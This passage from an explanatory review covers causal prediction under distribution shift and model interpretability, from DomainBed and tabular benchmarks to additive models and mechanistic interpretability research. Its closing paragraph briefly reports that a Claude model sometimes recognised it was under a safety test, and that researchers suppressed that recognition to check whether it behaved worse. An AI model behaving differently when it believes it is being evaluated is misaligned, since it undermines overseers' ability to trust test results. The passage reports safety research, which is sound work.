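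Suppose y = x + r + noise in the training data, where x, r and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature x is a cause of y, while r is only correlated with y, perhaps because of a hidden common cause. In the new environment, the strength of the link between r and y changes from 1 to s, so y = x + s·r + noise.

A regression on both features learns a weight of 1 for each. In the new environment, its error is (s − 1)·r plus the noise, so its expected squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². The error of a regression on x alone is s·r plus the noise, so its expected squared error is 1 + s².

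| Strength of the link, s | Error using both features | Error using x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (link gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The causal model predicts better only when s is below one half, meaning the link has lost more than half its strength. A spurious regularity can therefore weaken noticeably in the new environment and still be worth using. Restricting a model to causes protects against large changes but lowers accuracy when changes are small. A theorem that robust agents must have learned a causal model likewise concerns agents that cope with a wide range of shifts. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how large shifts usually are in practice, which is an empirical question.

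### Image benchmarks

Researchers in domain generalisation train models in several environments, which they call domains, and test them in a domain that was not in the training data. By 2020 the field had many competing methods but no common way to compare them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, built a shared testbed called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It contained seven collections of images and nine methods, including IRM and standard training. One collection, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network trains on three of these styles and then classifies images in the fourth.

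After training 45,900 networks, they found that no method reliably beat standard training. Standard training beat the best published results on four of the collections when it used a larger network than most earlier papers had used and randomly altered copies of the training images. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the previous best.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought some earlier claims of progress might have come from how researchers chose their settings. For example, researchers who choose the value of λ in IRM that works best in the test domain are using information they would not have in practice. Some researchers did not report how they chose their settings.

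The images also help explain the result. In every collection except the coloured digits, a new domain changes how the images look but probably not which label belongs to which image. The IRM paper partly anticipated this in a closing dialogue between two imaginary students, who conclude that when people label pictures by looking at them, the link from picture to label tends to be stable, so standard training has a good chance of working. They expect invariance to help more when the label comes from somewhere else, as when a scan is labelled with the result of a later biopsy.

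Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, still found that methods based on invariance did not consistently outperform standard training. They argue that the guarantees behind these methods require many varied training domains, and that a handful of domains is too few to check whether this requirement holds. The methods can also discard information that any good predictor needs, because they force representations to look alike across domains. Ensembles, which combine several networks or average one network's weights from different points in its training, have done much better than standard training without using any causal knowledge.

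The most recent attempt to fix the invariance approach, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026), uses a different kind of invariance for each of three causal structures. When the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, cases with the same label should have the same distribution of representations in every environment. When the features cause the label, cases with the same representation should have the same distribution of labels in every environment, which is the condition IRM enforces. When a hidden confounder also affects the label, the overall distribution of representations should be the same in every environment. During training, the method, SaCRL, measures how much the network violates each condition and gives the most weight to the one it violates least.

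In their version of the coloured-digits test, standard training scored 27.2%, IRM 21.3% and SaCRL 45.2%. They conclude that IRM did worse than standard training because it enforced the wrong invariance. But all three methods scored below the 50% expected from guessing between the two classes. The gap between IRM and standard training is also small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation above 11 points for both.

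Their explanation has two further problems. CIRCE, a method that enforces what they consider the right invariance for this task, did worst of all, at 10.3%. Arjovsky and colleagues had also already noted that the digit's shape satisfies both conditions in their version of the test, so enforcing either one should in principle lead to the right answer. The difference between 21.3% here and 66.9% in 2019 is probably due more to how each team trained its networks than to the choice of invariance.

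SaCRL also beat standard training on three DomainBed collections, by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome. However, Behnam and Wang chose the weight of its penalty by accuracy in the test domain, a practice Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had warned about. Behnam and Wang also trained only the network's last layers. When they trained the whole network on PACS and tested it on photographs, SaCRL scored 95.0%, standard training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four styles, so no method had much room to outperform the others. But with only the last layers trained, SaCRL averaged 64.3% on PACS, far below the 85.7% that standard training had reached in 2020 with a larger network trained in full.

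### Sixteen tasks about people

Premise 2 is hard to test on images because nobody can say which pixels cause a label. In a table of data about people, each column has a meaning, and an expert can say which columns are probably causes. Nastl and Hardt used such tables for the most direct test so far, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They collected 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each naturally divided into domains.

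For each task, the researchers consulted published studies, government institutions and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features into groups. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider group of "arguably causal" features also included features that probably affect the outcome but might be affected by it, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. Some tasks also had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome.

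One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Of the 25 features, four count as causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal group adds features such as obesity, diet, exercise and alcohol consumption. These affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also leads people to change how they live, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely.

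Nastl and Hardt then trained a wide range of models on each group of features and on all features together. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all features were the most accurate, up to the margin of error, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones. Models trained on the arguably causal features came second, and those trained on the strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer every time.

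The results also don't support defending premise 2 by arguing that causal models, though less accurate everywhere, lose less accuracy in new domains. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between old and new domains with all features than with causal features. The drop was clearly smaller with causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and that was because the model always predicted the more common outcome.

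Anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, were also useful when added to the causal features, improving accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks that had them. High blood pressure, for example, can help predict diabetes even if it does not cause it. Models that used only anti-causal features did no better than a constant guess in the old domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domains.

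In the eight tasks with enough training domains to use them, none of the methods designed to find invariance (IRM and four related methods) beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data did no better. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another well-known algorithm, PC, classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of their unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

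To check whether a few misclassified features had produced the result, the researchers trained another 468,000 models on altered sets of features. Removing features improved accuracy in new domains in only one task, predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. The feature whose removal helped was the skill the question tested, which is almost certainly causal.

In theory, a model using all the direct causes has the lowest worst-case error when interventions on the other variables can be arbitrarily large. Nastl and Hardt do not think they have refuted this, because their data sets may omit some of the causes and the shifts may be mild. They also mention a more basic doubt, familiar to social scientists, about whether causal relations are as universal as premise 2 assumes. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

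### Replies to the sixteen tasks

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. They found that many features labelled causal were among the least stable. In predicting income, for example, the relation between race or place of birth and income changed considerably from one domain to another. Many features labelled non-causal hardly changed. A model with all the features could rely on these, which helps explain why it did better.

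They suggest that the features were unstable either because Nastl and Hardt labelled them wrongly or because hidden confounders distorted their relation to the outcome. The second problem is probably common, because invariance holds for the outcome given *all* its direct causes, and a data set almost never contains them all. If the missing causes vary from place to place, the measured ones will seem to have different effects in different places. A cause may also be so badly measured that one of its effects predicts the outcome better.

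A feature can be stable without being a cause. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about biomarkers. If one biological process raises both the level of a protein in the blood and the risk of a disease, the protein level will predict the disease in every population where the biology is the same, even though changing that level would not affect the risk.

This reply defends the theorem but weakens premise 2 as practical advice. Machlanski and colleagues criticise the earlier study for not checking whether features were stable before including them as causes. But if engineers must check stability anyway, they could select the stable features directly, without working out which are causal. The advice to prefer causes is most useful when there is no data from the new environment, and experts must then identify the causes in advance, as Nastl and Hardt did. Machlanski and colleagues also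 ran a simulation much like the example with x and r above, and the causal model did better when the link reversed. They tried only s = 1 and s = −1, which leaves out the milder shifts that matter most for ordinary data.

Two methods from early 2026 had better results, and both treat causal structure as a preference instead of a strict filter. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from old ones. On US census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas, from California to Ohio, and from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three moves, a rival method that builds features from correlations did worse than the raw data. In artificial tests, CAFE's strongest rivals lost three to four times as much performance as it did, but those tests kept the causal mechanisms fixed by design, which favours a causal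 method.

*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) describes a method that searches for sets of features that give a low average error, with little variation between environments. It predicted better than competing methods on real tabular data with distribution shifts. The method is inspired by invariance, but a stable non-causal feature can meet its criteria as easily as a cause can.

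Advocates most often make the case for premise 2 in medicine, but there is little direct evidence for it there. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) searched for methods of building clinical prediction models that keep working in new populations. Only 18 of 1,761 articles qualified. The reviewers noted that causal methods are rarely used in practice, and they left comparing the approaches on the same data to future research. Fokoué nevertheless states that IRM, applied to scans from several hospitals, identifies anatomy as causal and image resolution as spurious, and so produces a model that works across hospitals. Benchmark results give little reason to expect this.

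### The cost of finding the right features

Even when conditions stay the same, an engineer can in theory use the causal graph to choose which features to keep. The best set is the Markov boundary, which consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. It is usually larger than the set of causes. Once a model has these features, all others are redundant. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using the Markov boundary helps in practice on 3,450 artificial tasks with 40 to 1,000 features each, generated from fully known causal models.

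Giving a model only the features in the true boundary cut the typical error by 35% for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and by 24% for a basic neural network. TabPFN, a large network pretrained to make predictions from tables, improved by 12%. Methods that already discard useless features improved by only 2% to 4%. The benefit was greatest when there were hundreds of features and most were redundant.

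Estimating the boundary from data, which is necessary in practice, removed most of the advantage. One of the three estimation algorithms finished fewer than a tenth of its runs with 80 features and none with 100. The other two stopped at around 200 features, below the range where the boundary helps most. TabPFN scored better with the estimated boundaries than with all features in at most 39% of tasks in any setting. Ridge regression sometimes improved much more often, including in 99% of tasks in one setting with 200 features.

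Wan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to causal discovery algorithms tending to be cautious about including features, so that they often leave out ones that are needed. This does more harm than including an unnecessary feature, which adds a little noise that shrinks as the data grow, because more data about the remaining features can't restore the missing information. Training and test data came from the same causal graph in every task, so the study didn't test whether causes stay reliable under a shift. It is relevant to premise 4 because it shows how much of the value of causal structure can disappear when nobody supplies the graph.

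### Predicting the effects of untested drugs

Causal models should be most likely to help when the new condition is an intervention that nobody has tried. Biologists face this problem constantly because human cells have about 20,000 genes, which makes roughly 200 million pairs that could be switched off, and laboratories can test only a tiny fraction. A model of how genes and proteins affect one another could in principle predict a drug's effects from its direct target.

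CellBox is a model of this kind. It uses a system of equations to describe how proteins in a cell influence each other over time, and it takes each drug's direct targets as given. It had predicted drug responses in a melanoma cell line better than a neural network and several other methods. *Causal Models, Prediction, and Extrapolation in Cell Line Perturbation Experiments* (Long, Yang and Do, 2022) compared it on the same data with a plain linear regression, which gives each drug a fixed effect on each protein and adds the effects together. The data covered 89 experiments with 12 drugs, alone or in pairs, and included measurements of 82 proteins and five other cell properties.

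When the test experiments used drugs that also appeared in training, the regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.947 with the true responses, against 0.926 for CellBox. Long and colleagues then left one drug at a time out of the training data. The regression had no data on the missing drug, so they set that drug's effect to zero. Its average correlation was still slightly higher, at 0.784 against 0.780 for CellBox. This crude assumption probably did little harm because the regression could still predict the contribution of a familiar drug when an experiment paired it with the missing one.

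The small data set also favoured the regression, which had to estimate about 1,000 effects of drugs on proteins and cell properties. A full network of influences among the 87 measurements has more than 7,500. Long and colleagues expect causal models to do better with more drugs and with measurements at several points in time. Their 2022 result comes from a single data set, so it shows that a causal model can fail to beat a simple baseline on the kind of task it is meant for, but not that larger or newer models will also fail.

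Their simulations show that the causal model needs accurate information about how drugs affect their targets to outperform regression. With 15 drugs, five proteins and the correct targets, the causal model made good predictions for a drug missing from its training data, while the regression made poor ones. They then gave the causal model wrong information about ten of the drugs by doubling the strength of each drug's direct effect on its targets. Its predictions became poor even for drugs in the training data, while the regression's predictions did not change because it does not use the targets.

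## What makes a model interpretable

Premise 3, that people cannot properly check or correct a system whose reasoning they cannot read, is false as a general statement about checking. If a computer reports that 8,051 equals 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check. Such an output is verifiable, meaning that an independent procedure can check it even if nobody understands how it was produced. A mathematical proof written for a proof-checking program is also verifiable. But if a model estimates a patient's chance of dying of pneumonia at 4%, nobody can check that figure at the bedside. The doctor later learns whether the patient died, but by then the treatment has affected the outcome. Premise 3 matters most for predictions like this one, which are common in medicine, criminal justice and lending.

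People who want to check a model's prediction can use an interpretable model, whose whole computation they can follow. Or they can keep an opaque model and use a separate method to explain its behaviour after training. A common example of such an after-the-fact explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer.

### Rudin's case against explanations

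Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models because explanations of opaque models must be wrong somewhere, and an interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists.

She supports the claim about explanations by arguing that an explanation that matched the opaque model on every input could replace the model. If it matches less often, say 90% of the time, it is wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which.

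Even a close match can mislead, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting rearrest. Their model used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, the journalists' model imitated its output with a different computation. The problem with saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence that it shows a flute.

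The dilemma proves less than Rudin wants, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A bank might tell an applicant, "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified." Anyone with access to the model can test this by lowering the debt by $1,000 and running the model again. If the applicant now qualifies, the statement is exactly true of that model. Rudin replies that such statements don't help people who have to combine a score with facts outside the data. COMPAS, for instance, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but many may not know that the score leaves it out. With a readable model, they would see the omission immediately. The disagreement is partly about who needs the explanation, since an applicant may need only one true statement about one decision, while a judge needs to know everything that went into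 the score.

Rudin also proposed banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The effect of either rule depends on her second claim.

### Why accurate, readable models might exist

In a 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many very different models often fit a data set about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this effect undermines the usual assumption that accuracy requires complexity, which Breiman's paper called the Occam dilemma.

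The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = { f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε }

Here F is the class of models considered, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and ε is the loss of accuracy the analyst will tolerate. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains neighbourhoods of similar functions, not just isolated ones. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, as a smooth curve can approximate a wiggly one. If every neighbourhood contains a simple function, a large Rashomon set contains several simple models nearly as accurate as the best. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this "under suitable assumptions", mainly that the simple class approximates the complicated one well enough.

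*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses randomness in the outcomes to explain why the set of near-best models should be large. Two people with the same age and criminal record may behave differently after release, so no model of those features can predict both correctly. This randomness makes measured error vary more from sample to sample, and complicated models then do worse on new data because they have fitted the noise. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of that class is close to the best, and by the argument about neighbourhoods, some still simpler models are probably close too.

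From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the nineteenth century. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Because the engineers could read the regression, they spotted errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac and commented on Breiman's paper when it was published. All his models with between 27 and 36 features performed equally well, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

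Rudin mostly acknowledges the limits of this argument. Even when a simple model is proven to exist, someone still has to find it, and searching for the best short rule list can be computationally very hard. The Rashomon effect also limits what people can learn about the world from a readable model. If fifty readable models fit equally well but their explanations differ, reading one shows little beyond how that model works. Rudin accepts this and recommends other methods for causal questions, such as comparing each person with nearly identical people who received a different treatment.

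### Additive models and the pneumonia patients

The best-known readable models that can compete with opaque ones are generalised additive models. They predict an outcome y from features x₁, x₂ and so on by adding up one curve per feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. β₀ sets the average level, and each fⱼ is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. A person reads the model by looking at the curves one at a time. Suppose the average patient has a 10% chance of dying, which is −2.2 on the log-odds scale. A fever that adds 1 point brings the total to −1.2, a probability of about 23%.

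Some features matter only in combination, so a later version adds a few terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as heat maps. The most widely used implementation, Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine, builds its curves from many very small decision trees.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used such a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A large project in the mid-1990s had tried to predict this so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. But another team member's algorithm, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

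Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted they were at low risk would have taken away the care that protected them. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned this pattern. They could have corrected that error, but they couldn't know whether the networks had learned others, perhaps a similar one about pregnant women, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients, although it was less accurate.

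Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 of these patients, each described by 46 features. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
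| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two rows are opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The additive model was at least as accurate as both on pneumonia, and it had also learned the asthma pattern. Its curves showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had missed these two patterns, which may have the same explanation as the asthma one. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

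The asthma case is good evidence that reading a model can expose errors that accuracy scores hide. The asthma pattern makes a model more accurate on test data from the same hospitals, so ordinary testing would not reveal it. Someone who already suspected a problem could have tested a network by changing the asthma entry and watching the prediction, but with the readable model, nobody had to guess where to look.

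The asthma curve was readable, but that did not make it causal. It correctly described how often asthmatic patients died with the care they received, whereas a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how often they would die without that care. This is the same difference between seeing and doing as in the hospital table, where doctors mostly treated the severe cases. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves causally, and note that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves for the other features.

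They propose letting an expert delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert cannot learn from the data how far to raise it, since few of these patients went without intensive care. The method also only corrects errors that look wrong to an expert. Doctors noticed the asthma curve because it contradicted what they knew. If a curve understated the danger of a high fever by half because feverish patients also got better care, it would still slope in the expected direction, and doctors would probably miss the error.

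The readmission model is only partly interpretable by the strict definition, because it has more than 4,000 terms and nobody can follow all of them. A doctor can still look at the few that matter most for one patient, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year, and these are terms the model actually uses to calculate its prediction.

### Accuracy on tables in 2025 and 2026

Caruana and colleagues compared methods on two tasks. *TabArena* (2025), a public leaderboard, compares methods on 51 tabular data sets. It rates them with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of contests that the stronger player wins. Here, a contest compares two methods' errors on the same data. A rating of 1,000 matches a random forest with default settings (*Lost in Aggregation*, 2026). The October 2026 figures come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues,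 2026).

| Method | Rating, June 2025 | Rating, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | not yet listed | 1,957 |
| RealMLP (ordinary network) | 1,569 | 1,476 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 1,411 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | 1,254 |
| Linear model | 919 | 988 |

Every method except Kumo-Tabular is shown in its strongest version, with tuned settings and several copies combined. Ratings depend on which other methods are included, so they can be compared only within a column. Based on the October 2026 ratings, LightGBM would be expected to beat the additive model in about 71% of contests, and Kumo-Tabular would be expected to beat it in about 98%.

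Elo counts wins but doesn't measure their size. The same leaderboard also reports how far, in percent, the best method's error on each data set was below a given method's, averaged across data sets. This gap was 20.6% for the additive model, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. So replacing a good additive model with boosted trees typically removes only about 4% of its error, while replacing it with the best pretrained network removes roughly 17%.

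*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the common claim that explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, are about as accurate as XGBoost, another popular form of boosted trees. The comparison depends on the settings, since a tuned explainable boosting machine is rated above XGBoost with default settings (1,209) but below tuned XGBoost (1,359).

The pretrained networks are a more serious challenge to Rudin. In July 2025 she wrote that neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems", and that the theory shows they can't. By October 2026 pretrained networks held all the top places on the leaderboard, and in November a newer version of one of them, LimiX-2, led with a score of about 1,998, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). The leaderboard does not sort its data sets by noise, so the gains could come mostly from the less noisy ones.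 The gains can also look modest when measured by accuracy. *TabTune* (2025) put that year's pretrained networks 2 to 4 percentage points ahead of boosted trees. The claim that readable models do as well on tables was a fair summary when the main competitors were boosted trees, but it is now wrong as a general rule. It may still be true of particular problems, such as predicting rearrest, so an analyst has to check each time.

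Many of these networks learned from causal models, though not of the task itself. TabPFN and TabAbax train on artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random causal graph, makes each variable a random function of its direct causes, and picks one variable as the target and some of the others as features. The network is trained to predict the target from a few labelled rows, over a vast number of tables, until it can do the same for a real table it has never seen. Cheng and colleagues found that better artificial tables alone raised their network's rating on numerical prediction by 228 points. The finished network still estimates only what to expect given the observed features, and people can't interpret it.

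### Why images and language are different

To be interpretable, additive models need features that mean something to a person, such as age or blood pressure. Individual pixels don't qualify. A curve showing how one pixel's brightness affects the probability of "dog" wouldn't help anyone understand the model, because moving the dog slightly would change which pixels matter. A network for images has to construct its own features, and these are the part that people can't interpret.

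Rudin also argues that image recognition has little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not random, so a complicated model can keep improving without fitting noise. The Rashomon set may then be small, and the argument that it contains a simple model no longer works. This is convincing for images but less so for language, where she makes the same argument, because several next words are usually possible, which makes prediction quite noisy. For language, the lack of ready-made readable features seems a better explanation.

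She thinks image networks can still be made partly interpretable, for instance by having them compare parts of a picture with typical examples, or by adding a concept layer, which describes the image in named human concepts that the network then uses to make its prediction. These designs keep the network, so they are hybrids in a way that an additive model is not.

### Sending the easy cases to a readable model

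A simpler hybrid leaves the opaque model unchanged and uses it less often. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, start with any trained opaque model and search for a few short rules that handle part of the data about as well as it does. If a rule applies to a new case, it gives the answer; otherwise, the case goes to the opaque model. This is a gated hybrid, and its coverage is the share of cases that the readable part decides. The search balances errors, rule length and coverage, so the user can choose how much accuracy to give up for more readable decisions.

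In predicting from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, accuracy hardly fell until the rules covered about half the cases. One version used two rules to cover 71.6% of people and was 85.0% accurate overall, compared with 85.6% for the opaque model alone. On a survey about juvenile delinquency, two rules covered 80% of cases, and accuracy was 90.6%, compared with 90.4% for the opaque model. On two other data sets, about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as the rules covered more cases.

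Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, replaced the approximate search with one that provably finds the best rules for a chosen level of coverage. On two of their three data sets, the rules could handle about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. They also derived a limit on the error of such hybrids that is tightest at intermediate coverage. This suggests that a mixture can be more accurate than either part alone, because simple rules are less likely to fit noise, but they advise caution because the limit is very loose.

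These are good results for premise 4, which requires an acceptable trade-off, but coverage can overstate how useful the rules are. The rules decide the easy cases and leave the rest to the opaque model, and those are often the cases where people most want reasons. In the census example, both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income came from the opaque model. If a lender used a similar system with rules that only approved loans, every rejected applicant would have an unexplained decision, however high the coverage. These studies are also far from showing that the method would work for a large language model. Most of their opaque models were combinations of decision trees, and the neural networks that Wang and Lin tried on two text tasks were small.

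### Whether readability helps people decide

Premise 3 is a claim about people, and researchers have tested it experimentally. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran several experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its output. The models were otherwise equivalent, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people could see.

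People who saw the model's short formula were better at predicting what it would do, so the model was interpretable in the ordinary sense. But they did not follow its good advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, such as overpricing an apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the formula overloaded participants with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment.

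In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was. They sometimes saw a model's prediction, and about half the clinicians also saw a saliency map of the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

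| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% |
| Normal model | 75.9% |
| Normal model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The maps for the biased models pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, which should have been a warning. But the maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the bias, which could be due to chance. This supports Rudin's low opinion of after-the-fact explanations, though the experiment did not include an interpretable model for comparison.

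Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants decided whether an explanation was worth the effort of engaging with it. Explanations reduced misplaced trust when the answer was hard to check without them and much easier to check with them. Anyone can see whether a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, but a doctor can't check a diagnosis in the same way from a highlighted patch of an X-ray.

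These results need not conflict with the pneumonia case, because the people reading the models were in different situations. Caruana and colleagues were looking for faults before anyone used the model, and they had time, medical knowledge and access to every curve. The participants in the experiments had to make one decision after another. Premise 3 is plausible for people who audit a model, although the main evidence for this is case histories without a comparison group. The experiments give little reason to think that people who use a model's advice day to day will catch its errors just because they are shown its reasoning.

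### Reading a trained network

Researchers in the rival approach, mechanistic interpretability, accept that large networks are opaque after training and try to work out what they compute. Rudin criticised explanations that only imitate a network's outputs, whereas these researchers examine its internal states. Each processing unit produces a number for each input, called its activation, and researchers can record, change or delete any of these numbers and run the network again. These experiments are easy to run, and researchers can observe every variable in the network, which they can't do with hospital patients.

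Causal abstraction uses this to test whether a network works in a particular way. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied it to a language model with 7 billion connection strengths in *Interpretability at Scale*. The model had to say whether a price lay within a range. The researchers proposed a small causal model of how it did so:

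- A is true if the price is at least the lower limit.
- B is true if the price is at most the upper limit.
- The answer is "yes" if A and B are both true.

To test this, researchers first find a part of the network's internal state that seems to represent A. They then run the network twice with a range of $3 to $5. At a price of $2, A is false and B is true, so the answer is "no". At $8, A is true and B is false, so the answer is again "no". They then repeat the $2 run but replace the state for A with its value from the $8 run. If the proposed model is right, A and B are now both true, and the network should answer "yes". Researchers do this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's answer matches the causal model's prediction. Wu and colleagues found a close match for this model and a poorer one for some alternatives.

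The test is a full causal intervention, do(A = true), inside a network, so it gives much stronger evidence than a saliency map. But someone has to propose the causal model and find the states that stand for its variables, and the search can be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild conditions, any network matches any algorithm if states can be matched to variables in arbitrarily complicated ways. They obtained a perfect score for a language model with random weights, which could not do the task. The method is informative only if researchers restrict how states may encode variables, for example to directions in the space of activations, and nobody has shown that such restrictions hold for networks in general.

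Another approach changes the training to make the resulting network easier to interpret. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing nearly all connection strengths to be zero. They then looked for the circuit for each task, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that can still do it. For simple tasks with computer code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. One such task is closing a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers could trace each step: early units detect the opening mark and record its type, and a later unit copies the type to the place where the closing mark belongs. These networks need far more computation than ordinary ones for the same performance, so the method remains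 a way to study small models. It falls between the two sides because the training encourages readability without specifying any of the content.

None of this has produced a full account of a large model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, sets out what the field could not yet do. Some leading teams have since changed their aims. In a late 2025 talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads this research at Google DeepMind, argued for judging methods by whether they help with practical safety problems. One case that influenced him was Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes recognised that it was undergoing a safety test. Without needing a full explanation of the model, researchers suppressed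 the internal states associated with that recognition and checked whether the model behaved worse.

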